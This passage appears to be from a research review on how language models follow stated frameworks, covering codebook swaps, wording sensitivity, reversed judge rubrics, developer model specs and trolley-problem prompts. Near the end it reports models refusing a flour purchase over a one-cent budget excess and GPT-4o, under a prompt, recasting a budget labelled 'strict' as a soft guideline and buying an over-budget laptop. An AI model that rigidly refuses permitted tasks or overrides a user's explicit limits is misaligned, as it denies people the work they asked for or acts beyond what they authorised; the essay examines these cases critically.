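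The redefinition tests differ from the swaps in more than the model used. The prompt in *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* explicitly redefines one word to mean another. For the swaps, Mishra and colleagues kept the instructions they had used with the intact codebook, so the model was not told that the rearrangement was deliberate. They also changed every name at once.

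Models seem to follow changed definitions better when fewer names are affected. In another experiment, Mishra and colleagues exchanged the definitions of only two categories and gave no examples. On the Pakistan reports, Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.562 against the new mapping, compared with 0.704 with the intact codebook. About half the reports belong to those two categories, so a model that ignored the exchange would probably have scored well below 0.562. Llama was therefore following the exchanged definitions in many cases. Mistral-7B scored only 0.245.

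Defenders of the view have a good reply to the complaint about strangeness, which is that real codebooks also depart from ordinary usage without any notice to the reader. ACLED's definition of a protest excludes violence by the participants, with no note that many people would still call a violent march a protest. The model has to notice the departure by reading a definition that looks ordinary. In that respect, a swapped codebook is closer to real use than an instruction that "letter" means "mouse".

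### Realistic definitions that disagree

Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, avoided the strangeness by using definitions that researchers had written for real datasets. Some datasets of abusive comments count only attacks on people's race, religion or similar characteristics, while others count any disruptive behaviour in a game. Casanova and colleagues gave nine models the definition from one dataset and had them label comments from another.

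Narrow definitions made the models label too few comments as abusive, by 7 to 12 percentage points, and broad definitions made them label too many, by 9 to 13 points. This counts against a strong version of the view, that models ignore the definition.

Other results support a weaker version of this view. What a model already associates with a word seems to affect its labelling even when the prompt includes a definition. Before the labelling, Casanova and colleagues asked each model to explain the concept in its own words and measured how similar the explanation was to the dataset's definition. Models whose explanations were closer tended to be more accurate on that dataset, with a correlation of 0.41 after allowing for differences between datasets. The correlation stayed positive when the prompt included the definition.

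Casanova and colleagues also report that added instructions or examples corrected only 34.8% of the errors models made when given just the name of the task, and 20.8% of those made with a stated confidence above 90%. These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because a definition borrowed from a different dataset produced an average accuracy of 82.6%, slightly higher than the 82.0% for the datasets' own definitions. This may be because the human coders had not followed their definitions closely, in which case a model that did would sometimes be marked wrong. The shifts in how many comments the models labelled as abusive don't depend on the human labels in this way.

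### The experiment that would decide between the two views

The most direct test would run the same swap on frontier models with full, realistic codebooks. None of the studies cited here did this, though someone else may have. Halterman and Keith, He and colleagues, and Mishra and colleagues used real codebooks but only open-weight models. Fonseca and Cohen, and Mohammadi and colleagues, included GPT-4, which is now several generations old, and gave it short definitions of a few categories. Casanova and colleagues tested nine models, including GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, neither of which is a current frontier model.

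A test of this view should compare prompts that say the unusual definitions are intentional with prompts that don't. It should also include realistic disagreements, such as events in news reports that count as protests for the Crowd Counting Consortium but not for ACLED. Researchers would also need to run the model without a codebook, to find the cases where its default label differs from the codebook's, and to have human coders do the same task, to show how much adherence is reasonable to expect.

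If frontier models followed the definitions on nearly all the discriminating cases without a notice that the departures from ordinary usage were intentional, stating the framework would be enough, at least for codebooks like these. If they kept giving their default answers even with the notice, familiar meanings would be overriding the stated definitions. If they followed the definitions only with the notice, each side would be partly right, and researchers would have to find where their codebook departs from ordinary usage and point out those departures in the prompt.

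## The view that wording sways the answer as much as content

Most of the experiments described so far used one phrasing of each prompt. People who think wording matters as much as content doubt such results, because a model's verdict can change when someone reorders the options or rewords the question, even if the prompt contains the whole framework.

In 2023 and 2024, several studies found that paraphrasing a prompt or changing its separators or capital letters changed benchmark scores. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a gap of 45 points between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat. The models tested are long out of date, so the case for the view now depends on later work, much of it about law.

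### Why courts have an interest

American judges often read a statute or contract by its ordinary meaning, as ordinary speakers of English would understand it. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.*, the question was whether installing an in-ground trampoline was "landscaping" under a contractor's insurance policy. Judge Kevin Newsom described in a 2024 concurring opinion how he had asked chatbots "What is the ordinary meaning of landscaping?" He later did the same with "physically restrained", in a case about threatening someone with a gun.

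Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, recount his argument that models should be able to predict how ordinary people use words because they train on an enormous range of text, from novels to comment threads. In the second case, he described a more modest role for them, alongside dictionaries and other traditional tools.

Ordinary meaning is an unusual framework because it relies on the familiar associations a model uses by default. Someone writing a codebook wants the model to set those associations aside, whereas Newsom wanted to know what they were. A model's preference for familiar meanings is therefore not a problem here, but it must report the same meaning each time, and the public must share that meaning. If the answer changes with the phrasing, a lawyer can try different versions until one favours the client, then show the court only that one. Purushothama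 and colleagues call this "prompt shopping".

### The same question, twenty times

We need to know how often a model's answer changes when the wording stays the same before we can blame the wording for a changed answer. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) measured this on 500 hard cases from US federal appeals courts, each decided with one judge dissenting. OpenAI's o1 model condensed each case into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side, and changed the names because the models being tested had probably seen the original decisions in training.

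GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 were then asked which party should win. Each model received each question 20 times, with identical wording and at temperature 0, where the software should always pick the most likely token. Even so, Claude picked each party at least once on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini on 50.4%.

A question counted as unstable if even one of its 20 answers differed, and on many of GPT-4o's and Gemini's unstable questions nearly all the answers agreed. The chance that two runs would disagree was therefore well below 43% or 50%. Instability depended more on the model than on the case. Only 24 questions were unstable for all three models, though that is about twice the 11 or 12 we would expect if their instability were unrelated.

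The companies don't disclose enough about how they run these models to explain the variation. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme suggest that servers may round numbers slightly differently or add them in a different order. The models reasoned step by step before answering, so a tiny difference early on could presumably change the rest of the analysis. A legal expert compared pairs of opposing answers and found no unsound analysis, only differences in how the model weighed the arguments.

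All of this variation occurred with identical wording, so it is run-to-run noise rather than wording sensitivity. It complicates any study of wording, because if a researcher rewords a question once and the verdict changes, the rewording may not be the cause.

### The same question in nine forms

Purushothama and colleagues varied the form of the question. Each of their 138 scenarios quotes an insurance policy's definition of a type of cover and then describes a loss. In one, the policy covers damage to the car or to "car accessories (while in or on the car)", and the policyholder's GPS unit breaks in a minor accident while in the car. The model has to decide whether the policy covers the loss, going by how ordinary speakers would understand "accessory". The prompt therefore includes the framework but leaves a word in it undefined.

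The researchers asked about each scenario in nine ways. Some questions ended in "yes or no" and others in "no or yes". Some asked whether the person was *not* covered, or whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement about the cover. Others offered lettered options in either order. They tested GPT-4 and 14 open-weight models, which makes 2,070 combinations of model and scenario. In 2,061 of them, the model gave one verdict for some versions of the question and the opposite verdict for others.

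That figure sounds worse than it is. One dissenting answer out of nine breaks unanimity, and one of the nine forms asks whether the model disagrees that someone is not covered, which the researchers acknowledge is hard for people too. Some models' answers hardly varied with the scenario, and three models gave the same verdict in all 138 cases when asked the plain yes-or-no question. A model that always answers "yes" will contradict itself when the question contains "not", so its contradictions are little evidence of how a competent model handles phrasing.

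GPT-4 was much more consistent than the others. It gave the same verdict in at least seven of the nine forms for 125 of the 138 scenarios, although all nine agreed for only five. When the researchers left out the four forms that most often produced a dissenting verdict, the models were still unanimous only 33% of the time, so the awkward questions don't explain all the variation.

The researchers also compared the models with people, using an earlier survey of more than 1,300 native English speakers in the United States. GPT-4, when asked the plain yes-or-no question, came closest to the human answers. Even after the researchers used those answers to choose the best cut-off between "covered" and "not covered", it matched the majority in only 83% of scenarios. Always choosing "covered" would have matched 61%. In one scenario, an artist fills an upstairs bathtub with paint, the tub cracks,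 and the paint damages her walls. Her policy covers a sudden flow of water from an internal source. GPT-4 strongly favoured cover, but only 17% of people thought the damage was covered.

People in the survey answered only one form of the question, so we don't know how consistent they would have been across all nine. People's survey answers also change with the wording. The study therefore shows that these models are inconsistent, but not that they are more inconsistent than the public whose usage they are supposed to report.

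### Renumbering a rubric

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, dealt with the noise problem directly. They studied LLM judges, language models that score texts, usually against a rubric. They kept every description in the rubric but reversed the numbers, so that "5 = Excellent" became "1 = Excellent". They then subtracted each reversed score from 6, which turns a 1 back into a 5. If a judge follows the descriptions, its converted score should match its score under the original rubric.

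They also ran the original rubric twice, to see how often each judge agreed with itself when nothing had changed. The effect of reversal is then

agreement between two identical runs − agreement between the original and reversed runs

The table gives the results for five of the seven judges on SummEval, a set of 1,600 summaries.

| Judge | Two identical runs agree | Original and reversed agree | Difference (points) |
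|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 90.1% | 65.2% | 25 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 97.7% | 80.8% | 17 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 78.2% | 70.5% | 8 |
| gpt-5.4 | 86.2% | 81.9% | 4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 80.6% | 77.9% | 3 |

The reversal affects Gemma more than gpt-5.4, although both models show about the same amount of disagreement in the reversed runs. Gemma almost always reproduces its own scores when the rubric stays the same, so most of its disagreement comes from the reversal. Much of gpt-5.4's disagreement would have occurred without it.

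Kim and colleagues tested seven judges on five sets of texts, making 35 configurations. Reversal lowered agreement in 34 of them, and by more than 2 points in 30. The exception was gpt-5.4 on JudgeBench, where each response is either objectively correct or not. Larger judges didn't necessarily do better. The 122-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 did worse than the 27-billion-parameter version on four of the five sets. The confidence intervals are much wider for OpenAI's proprietary models than for the open-weight ones.

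On BiGGen-Bench, which ranks AI systems by the quality of their responses, reversing the scoring scale changed the top-ranked system for two of the seven judges. Averaging a normal score with a reversed score, converted back to the normal scale, usually came closer to human ratings than a single score did. But in a comparison of four open-weight judges across the five sets, this mixed average never clearly beat both the average of two normal scores and the average of two reversed ones, so some of the benefit comes from scoring twice.

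Reversing a scale may not test wording at all. The number 5 suggests "best" much as the label "protest" suggests its ordinary meaning, so reversing the scale is a lot like swapping definitions between labels. A judge that makes mistakes on the reversed scale may be following a familiar association, which would support the view that familiar meanings override stated definitions. A purer test of wording would paraphrase the descriptions and leave the numbers alone. Kim and colleagues also didn't give the reversed rubric to human raters, who might well make mistakes too.

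### How much of the sensitivity comes from scoring

The main reply is that researchers have often mistaken a change in an answer's form for a change in its content. Many benchmarks score answers with a program that looks for a fixed format, or that compares the probabilities of the option letters without letting the model write anything. If a new phrasing of the question leads the model to write out the correct option instead of its letter, the program may mark it wrong.

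Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested this view with seven models, six benchmarks and 12 prompt templates per benchmark. They scored the answers by the usual automatic methods and again with an LLM judge that checked whether each answer meant the same as the correct one. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates under automatic scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the LLM judge, the standard deviation was half a point. The judge also made the ranking of the four open models more consistent, raising the average correlation between templates from 0.30 to 0.92.

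Two checks address the concern that using an LLM judge to show that models are steady is circular. Hua and colleagues got a similar result without a judge on MATH, where the scoring program could recognise equivalent mathematical expressions. They also had people check 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates, and the people largely agreed with the judge.

The human check is less reassuring about individual answers than about averages. On 73% of the questions, the model was right under every template or wrong under every template. On the other 27%, at least one template changed the result, and on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the figure was 48%. Average accuracy can stay flat while this happens, because a template that spoils some answers repairs others. That may not matter to someone ranking models, but a party to a lawsuit has only one case. (Hua and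 colleagues didn't repeat identical prompts, so some of these changes could be noise.)

The reply applies to some of the legal evidence. Purushothama and colleagues took their verdicts from the probabilities of the model's first token, which is close to one of the methods Hua and colleagues criticise. They compared this with reading the written answers by hand and judged the probabilities more reliable, but the models could not reason before giving a verdict. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme let the models write a full analysis before asking for the winner, so errors in extracting the answers are unlikely to explain their result.

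A more important difference is that all six of Hua and colleagues' benchmarks have known answers. Suppose a model gives 95% probability to one answer, and a new phrasing lowers this to 85%. At temperature 0, the model still gives the same answer. If the probability starts at 52%, a much smaller shift changes the answer. Phrasing should therefore matter most in borderline cases, which are the cases that reach an appeals court. Hua and colleagues may be right about benchmarks, but they haven't shown that wording is harmless in contested judgements.

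### What newer models do

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, both from 2025, on six multiple-choice benchmarks. On average, even the most harmful type of paraphrase lowered Claude's accuracy by only 0.38 points, but it lowered GPT-5's by 5.66. GPT-5 was running with minimal reasoning, which may have hurt its results. Changes to individual words, including typos, lowered accuracy more, by 6.5 points for Claude and 9.3 for GPT-5.

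These are again averages over questions with known answers. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and the researchers note that this may have made some questions easier by standardising the language. They also ran each condition only once, so they can't separate the effect of wording from noise, and they treat their estimate of the variation due to the prompt as an upper bound.

Reasoning before answering seems to make a model's verdicts less sensitive to rewording. Purushothama and colleagues cite a follow-up study by Petersen and colleagues (2026), which tested GPT-5 on similar insurance questions. With reasoning, GPT-5's verdicts were relatively robust to changes in the prompt, but they still didn't track human judgements well. A model can therefore be consistent about a word's ordinary meaning and still be wrong about how people use it.

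Reasoning doesn't seem to help with typos. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), GPT-5.4 lost 14.7 points of accuracy to keyboard errors when it reasoned first, the largest loss among the frontier configurations tested. But typos can destroy information that a paraphrase would keep, so this is weak evidence about rewording.

### Asking many times, or in fixed words

Some legal scholars think courts can manage the variation. In *Asking GPT for the Ordinary Meaning of Statutory Terms*, Engel and McAdams (2024) ran each prompt 100 times, with questions such as whether a "vehicle" includes a bicycle or a skateboard. They treat the spread of replies, rather than any single reply, as the evidence. Repeating a prompt is a sensible way to handle run-to-run noise, but it doesn't address the effect of wording, because 100 runs of one prompt only give a precise estimate of how the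 model responds to that prompt.

*The ordinary meaning bot* proposes a locked prompt, which would make prompt shopping harder. Its author, Kruse, had GPT-4o simulate the 2,835 participants in an earlier survey on the meaning of "vehicle" and found no statistically significant difference between its responses and theirs. Comparing a model with people is the right kind of check, but one survey is a narrow basis for using the tool on other words. Locking the prompt also hides sensitivity to wording without removing it, because the court would get consistent answers even if an equally fair phrasing would have produced the opposite answer.

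Arbel and Hoffman's *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) provides the best evidence on the optimists' side. The researchers removed a negotiated term from real contracts and had models predict it from the rest of the document. The models were right 88% of the time, compared with 59% for experienced lawyers. Their predictions stayed the same across different models and prompts but changed when the researchers changed other terms in the contract, so the answers depended on the content and not the phrasing.

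However, contracts contain a lot of evidence about their missing terms, far more than a model has when it is asked whether a trampoline is landscaping. The models also did much worse, at about 60%, when the parties had chosen something unusual.

### Comparing wording with content on the same cases

To find out whether wording matters *as much as* content, researchers would have to vary both on the same contested cases. In the GPS scenario, they could ask the original question twice to measure noise, then ask it in several other ways that independent readers agree are equivalent. Finally, they could change a relevant fact, so that the GPS unit breaks on a kitchen table. The policy covers accessories only "while in or on the car", so a model that had found the loss covered should now reverse its verdict. The test should use current models that can reason before answering, and people should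 check the written answers so that scoring errors don't count as changes of verdict.

If the verdict changed in 5% of the repeats, 6% of the rewordings and 90% of the cases with a relevant change of fact, the view would be wrong about that model. If rewording changed 40% of the verdicts, no court should rely on a single prompt, however carefully written. Researchers should also ask people the same questions, showing each person only one version. If the majority verdict among people changed just as often, that would probably be because "accessory" has no settled ordinary meaning in those cases, and a steadier model would only hide that from the judge.

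## The view that filling gaps with common sense is useful

An insurance policy that covers "car accessories" may never define "accessory", and a definition would contain more undefined words. Defenders of gap-filling argue that if every prompt similarly leaves something out, a model that used only the written text could hardly answer at all. For them, the important question is how well the model fills the gaps.

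Everyday requests leave out far more than insurance policies do. Someone who asks for a seven-day trip to China in July doesn't add that each day's sights should be close together, or that the plan should mention visas. A good travel agent would attend to both without being asked. On this view, users usually want the model to fill such gaps with common sense, and they can ask again if the result isn't what they wanted.

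That last remedy suits people chatting with a model better than it suits developers. Yang and colleagues point out that a person chatting needs only one satisfactory answer, whereas a developer's prompt has to work on many inputs that the developer will never read. A researcher who uses a model to label 10,000 news reports is in the same position as the developer.

### How developers design defaults

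In the October 2025 edition of its *Model Spec*, OpenAI ranks instructions by authority. The highest rules cannot be changed by anyone in a conversation. OpenAI's system-level rules come next, followed by instructions from developers and then those from users. Guidelines rank last, and context alone can override them. For example, a user who asks the model to speak like a realistic pirate has implicitly lifted the guideline against swearing. In its 2026 account of the Spec, OpenAI says that context can change defaults such as tone and style, but that only an explicit instruction can change defaults such as truthfulness and objectivity.

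OpenAI writes these defaults down because a request without further instructions often has several reasonable answers. A request for code could call for a runnable program or a program with a detailed explanation. A model could in theory work out the better choice from general principles each time, but OpenAI considers this impractical.

Under the Spec, a model should consider the intent behind an instruction as well as its literal wording, and should generally assume that users have goals like those of "an average, reasonable human being". If someone pastes an error message without a question, it should try to explain the error. If the intent is unclear, it should make a safe guess where it can, state its assumptions and ask questions where appropriate. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user wants to book a business trip to London. The model replies that it will assume non-stop flights, lists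 the other details and asks for approval before booking anything. However, while a model may advise a user on a dispute with a colleague, it must never message the colleague on its own.

Under the Spec, quoted text has no authority of its own, so a codebook pasted in quotation marks is only information until the user tells the model to label by it. The Spec also lets the model set aside an instruction it suspects is a mistake, such as when a user forgets the word "not". This gives the model some justification for ignoring an unexplained swap of a codebook's definitions.

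OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully behave as the Spec describes. It has updated the Spec twice since October 2025. The summaries in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) mention principles for teenage users, the handling of false premises and a new section on capabilities and limits, but no change to how defaults work.

Anthropic relies less on rules. In *Claude's new constitution*, the post that introduced its constitution for Claude, the company grants that specific rules make a model's actions more predictable and easier to test, but warns that they can work badly in situations nobody anticipated, or "when followed too rigidly". It therefore keeps fixed rules, which it calls hard constraints, for some especially high-stakes behaviours, and otherwise wants Claude to apply broad principles with judgement. According to *Claude's Constitution* (2026), the document doesn't fully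 fit some of the company's specialised models, so its defaults may not carry over to them.

Anthropic puts some smaller defaults in the system prompt, such as the use of formatting. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, quotes an instruction in Claude Opus 4.5's system prompt to leave out bullet points, headers and bold type if the user explicitly asks for that.

### Which unstated requirements models meet

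Yang and colleagues measured how often models meet a task's requirements without being told them. To collect candidate requirements, they had GPT-4o extract them from existing prompts (including some published by Anthropic and Google), brainstorm ways the task could go wrong, and criticise the outputs of three smaller models. The researchers removed near-duplicates and overly specific items, and three annotators then marked the requirements they thought important for each task. One vote was enough to keep a requirement, and each task ended up with 20.

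Each test prompt listed ten of a task's 20 requirements. The researchers moved this window of ten along the list from prompt to prompt, so that each requirement appeared in half the prompts. A short program or GPT-4.1-mini checked each output against all 20. A person reviewed 1,095 of these verdicts and agreed with 95.6% of them on average.

A model counted as having guessed a missing requirement if at least 98% of its outputs met it. Across GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama-3.3-70B, the models guessed correctly in 41.1% of cases. o3-mini, the only reasoning model of the three, did so in 44.7%. Yang and colleagues call this a 20.2% increase over Llama, which must be a relative increase and puts Llama at about 37%.

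The table breaks the average down in three ways, by what a requirement concerns, when it applies and where it came from.

| Type of requirement | Number | Guessed when missing |
|---|---|---|
| Format | 5 | 70.7% |
| Content | 45 | 39.9% |
| Style | 10 | 32.0% |
| Applies to every input | 36 | 53.2% |
| Applies only under some condition | 24 | 22.9% |
| From existing prompts | 21 | 65.2% |
| From brainstorming | 14 | 40.0% |
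| From analysing errors | 25 | 21.5% |

Models did best on format requirements, such as avoiding special characters, but that figure is based on only five requirements. The 22.9% for conditional requirements, such as warning about weather that could affect the planned activities, is based on more requirements and matters more here. The checking model was told to pass any output to which a requirement didn't apply, so the 22.9% probably overstates the models' performance.

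Most rules in a framework apply only under certain conditions. A codebook's exclusion of violent events makes no difference to a report on a peaceful march, just as a visa requirement makes no difference to a domestic trip. The overall figure of 41.1% therefore overstates how often a model will guess a rule that someone left out of a codebook.

The high rate for existing prompts suggests that developers often specify things models would do anyway. Only about 14% of those requirements were conditional, compared with 40% of the whole set. Developers seem to have specified the obvious requirements and missed the ones that models were unlikely to guess.

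The exact percentages are uncertain. The 98% threshold is stricter than the checkers' own agreement with a human reviewer, so some requirements have probably been misclassified. When Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment on health advice and lesson plans, models guessed only 25.1% of the unstated requirements. They met requirements 59.5% of the time when unstated and 83.6% when stated. The researchers report that the findings also held for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a newer reasoning model. The gap between stated and unstated requirements persisted in these tests, but how often models guess correctly depends on the task.

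### The cost of writing everything down

Yang and colleagues found that models follow requirements less reliably when a prompt tries to state them all. When a prompt contained a single requirement, models met it 98.7% of the time on average. With 19 requirements, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama-3.3-70B. GPT-4o's compliance with a request to use analogies and examples dropped by 81.3%.

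Some requirements conflict. For example, an explanation of code that a beginner can follow is harder to write if it must also describe the error handling and every library. About 11% of pairs conflicted, meaning that stating one requirement lowered compliance with the other by more than 5%. But compliance also fell where the researchers saw no conflict, which they attribute to the models' limited ability to follow many instructions at once.

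The proposed remedy is to choose which requirements to leave out of the prompt. One method tries nine combinations of included and omitted requirements, then keeps the prompt whose outputs best meet the whole list, including the requirements left out. For prompts with 19 requirements, this raised Llama's average compliance by 3.8 points and roughly halved the prompts' length. Another method, which gained 5.8 points, uses COPRO, an existing program that has a model rewrite a prompt repeatedly, and scores each version on every requirement.

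Most of these gains came from product descriptions and code explanations. On travel advice, both methods gained less than one point. The researchers also gave the ordinary version of COPRO the same budget on the code task, and it scored within 0.2 points of their improved version. The evidence is therefore stronger for leaving requirements out than for any particular way of choosing them.

This finding does not justify shortening a codebook. Yang and colleagues asked for a single text that met 19 demands, whereas a model labelling a news report has to find the rules that apply to it and return one label. He and colleagues found that a fuller codebook helped their models with that task. But a prompt that requires a grade, written feedback, a particular tone and comments on 15 criteria is much closer to what Yang and colleagues tested.

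### When a model follows a rule too literally

Defenders also point to the opposite failure, in which models follow instructions too literally. *From Literal to Liberal* (Khan, 2025) describes an experiment by DiSorbo, Ju and Aral in which a user asked a model to buy flour on a $10 budget. The flour cost $10.01, and the models almost always refused to buy it. Few people who set that budget would want to go without flour to save a cent. Asking the models to reason step by step helped only slightly, but fine-tuning them on people's explanations of their own decisions worked much better.

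Khan tried to get a similar improvement from a prompt alone. His prompt tells the model to separate the user's goal from the explicit rule, classify the rule as a hard constraint or a soft guideline, and then compare the consequences of keeping and breaking it before deciding. He tested GPT-4o on 20 scenarios in which a rule conflicts with its apparent purpose. The model gave the answer he considered right in 16 scenarios with a plain question, 15 with "Let's think step by step" added, and 19 with his prompt.

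The differences are small, with the plain question only one scenario apart from step-by-step reasoning and three apart from Khan's prompt. Khan also set the expected answers himself, and he built every scenario around a conflict between a rule and common sense, which favoured a prompt that encourages exceptions. The plain question already succeeded in 80% of cases, which is evidence against the idea that models are hopelessly rigid.

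In one scenario, a company has budgeted $1,500 for a new employee's laptop, but the laptop costs $1,501.50. GPT-4o refused to buy it when asked plainly. With Khan's prompt, it described the budget as "strict", then classified it as a soft guideline and bought the laptop. Many managers would be pleased with that, but not one who had written "strict" because the accounts department rejects anything over the limit.

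The one scenario that Khan's prompt got "wrong" concerned a user who wants a home assistant to disable a smoke detector for 15 minutes during maintenance. Khan's expected answer was to do it, and the model refused on grounds of safety. He then argued that the refusal was the better response. If the person who wrote the answer key can change his mind about what common sense requires, it is a shaky standard for deciding when to depart from a written rule. (It is shakier still on moral questions, where reasonable people start from different defaults.)

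Models can be over-literal, yet there is also evidence that they neglect definitions in favour of familiar meanings. A possible explanation for the difference is that "protest" has a familiar meaning that competes with the rule, whereas "$10" does not. A model can apply the budget by comparing two numbers.

The flour case also differs from most frameworks in the purpose of its rule. The budget is a means of getting flour without overspending, and an extra cent hardly affects either aim. ACLED's minimum number of people for a protest exists so that different coders count the same events. Two people with banners outside a town hall are one short, which a sensible observer might consider close enough, but if a model relaxed the threshold whenever a case seemed close, its counts would not be comparable with those of other coders. Using common sense about the purpose of a measurement rule therefore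 usually means following it literally.

People use "common sense" to mean both filling a gap when the framework doesn't settle the case and making an exception when the framework does settle it but the result looks silly. The argument that no prompt can cover everything supports only filling gaps. Making exceptions needs a separate argument about what the rule is for, and the model often lacks the information to make that argument. OpenAI similarly concedes in its account of the Spec that a model rarely knows the user's full situation or what the user will do with the answer.

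### Defaults that suit most users but not a specialist framework

The main objection to filling gaps with common sense is that a guess that suits an average user is often wrong for a specialist. Someone who supplies a codebook usually does so because ordinary usage isn't good enough. A good default helps less as a framework departs further from ordinary usage, as Wu and Xiao's results for redefined common words illustrate.

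A default can also change when the developer updates the model. Yang and colleagues compared three versions of GPT-4o and three generations of Llama's 70-billion-parameter model. Compliance with most requirements held steady or improved from one version to the next, but it fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of the unstated requirements, nearly twice the rate for stated ones. The health and lesson tasks showed the same contrast, at 4.3% and 2.3%. Between the May and August 2024 versions of GPT-4o, outputs became 48% less likely to be easy to skim when the prompt didn't ask for this. Newer versions tend to follow instructions better, which helps them keep meeting stated requirements but not those the old version happened to meet by default.

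OpenAI made several such changes to ChatGPT in early 2026. On 10 January, it reduced the standard thinking time of GPT-5.2 Thinking because users preferred faster responses. It also reduced the "Extended" setting by mistake, and restored it on 4 February. Later in January, it made the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational. When it withdrew GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March, existing conversations continued automatically on newer models. A researcher halfway through coding a set of reports in one of those conversations would have finished with a different model.

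OpenAI published these changes, so "without notice" is not quite fair. But a note that a model has become more conversational doesn't help anyone predict whether it will now label a violent march differently, and OpenAI couldn't have announced an accidental change in advance. Changes to system prompts are even harder to track because, as the article in Lawfare points out, the prompts can change rapidly and labs other than Anthropic keep theirs private.

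### What defenders can reply

Defenders can fairly say that these are reasons to manage defaults, since every prompt relies on some. A developer can use a dated version of a model through the API, as Yang and colleagues did with GPT-4o, and change versions only after testing the new one. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, it left the API unchanged. Yang and colleagues also recommend listing every requirement that matters, whether or not the prompt states it, and checking outputs against the whole list after each change of prompt or model. If a new version stops meeting a requirement by default, the developer can add it to the prompt.

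This works only for requirements that the developer has thought of. Finding the others by reading outputs takes a lot of reading. If each output independently has probability p of revealing a problem, the number of outputs someone must read to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once is

N = log(0.05) / log(1 − p)

Yang and colleagues calculate p by multiplying the share of inputs to which the requirement applies, the share of those on which the model violates it, and the chance that the reader notices. If a requirement applies to 20% of inputs, the model violates it half the time and the reader notices every violation, then p is 0.1 and N is 29. If it applies to only 2% of inputs, N rises to about 300. Exceptions in a codebook can easily be that rare, and few people will read 300 outputs after every update.

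A researcher with a written codebook is better placed than most developers, because the codebook already lists the requirements. Its exclusions and thresholds belong in the prompt, since they are the conditional rules that models guess worst. The defence of gap-filling properly applies to cases the codebook doesn't fully cover, such as a report of a march that doesn't clearly fit its definitions. A human coder would have to use common sense there too, and could leave a note explaining the decision. A model's guess may be just as sensible, but it is much less useful if the model returns only a label, without disclosing that the codebook didn't fully cover the case.

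## What the default is when no framework is given

Defenders of gap-filling usually call the model's default "common sense". The term implies that a model has only one default and that it resembles what ordinary people would think. Moral judgement is a good area for testing both ideas because researchers have compared prompts that supply an ethical theory with prompts that don't.

Two theories come up throughout this work. Utilitarianism holds that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall. It is the best-known kind of consequentialism, the view that only outcomes matter. Deontology holds that duties and rules can make an act right or wrong whatever its outcome. The standard test case is the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless you pull a lever that diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. A utilitarian would pull the lever,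 but a strict deontologist may refuse because they believe it is wrong to kill an innocent person even to save others.

### Trolley problems with and without a theory

Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Pull or Not to Pull?*, gave 14 models 27 versions of the trolley problem, some of them absurd (one puts the Mona Lisa at risk, and another requires a choice between a cat and five lobsters). They told each model that it was an ethics expert. In nine conditions they added that it was guided by a particular perspective, such as utilitarianism or loyalty to family, and in the tenth they added nothing. Some of the added instructions were a single sentence and others listed several rules, so they fall somewhere between naming a framework and stating it.

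The table gives the averages. Its last column shows how far the models' choices were from the public's votes on the same dilemmas, and lower numbers mean a closer match.

| Perspective | Pulled the lever | Explanation contradicted the answer | Distance from public votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 82% | 5% | 0.82 |
| Virtue ethics | 80% | 5% | 0.73 |
| Altruism | 76% | 6% | 0.72 |
| Fairness | 67% | 6% | 0.68 |
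| None (default) | 66% | 8% | 0.76 |
| Deontology | 63% | 14% | 0.77 |
| Egoism | 61% | 8% | 0.76 |
| Safety first | 44% | 7% | 0.75 |
| Obeying the law | 37% | 7% | 0.74 |
| Loyalty to family | 31% | 9% | 0.78 |

Telling the models to be utilitarian raised the rate of pulling by 16 points over the default, and telling them to put family first lowered it by 35.

The default's average on this measure is almost identical to those of fairness and deontology, but the conditions can still differ on individual dilemmas. In the dilemma with the cat and the lobsters, the models saved the lobsters 41% of the time by default and 81% of the time under fairness. The 3-point gap between the default and deontology could also be due to chance, since each model answered each dilemma only once per condition.

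The models often disagreed with one another. In the grid of individual choices that Ding and colleagues published, all the models made the same choice on only 11 of the 27 dilemmas. For example, they all pulled the lever in the original trolley problem, and they all sacrificed themselves to save five people. The grid isn't labelled with a condition, but its overall rate of pulling the lever is close to the default's.

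Five of the nine instructed perspectives were closer to the public votes than the default was, which is not what we would expect if the default were common sense. The two models that matched the public best by default agreed with the majority on 59% of the dilemmas. An individual voter agrees with the majority about 68% of the time on average, based on the vote counts for 22 of the dilemmas. With so few dilemmas, the gap could be chance, but the comparison gives no evidence that the default is especially close to lay opinion.

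The figures for single dilemmas need caution because some are inconsistent within the paper. Public support for self-sacrifice is 82% in the text but 38% in the table of votes. If the table is right, most people don't share the models' unanimous default of choosing self-sacrifice to save five strangers, perhaps because a model has no life to lose. The control condition also isn't quite neutral, because it tells the models that they are ethics experts and orders them to answer without evasion. Few users do this, and a model might hedge or decline without those instructions.

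### What the models agree on

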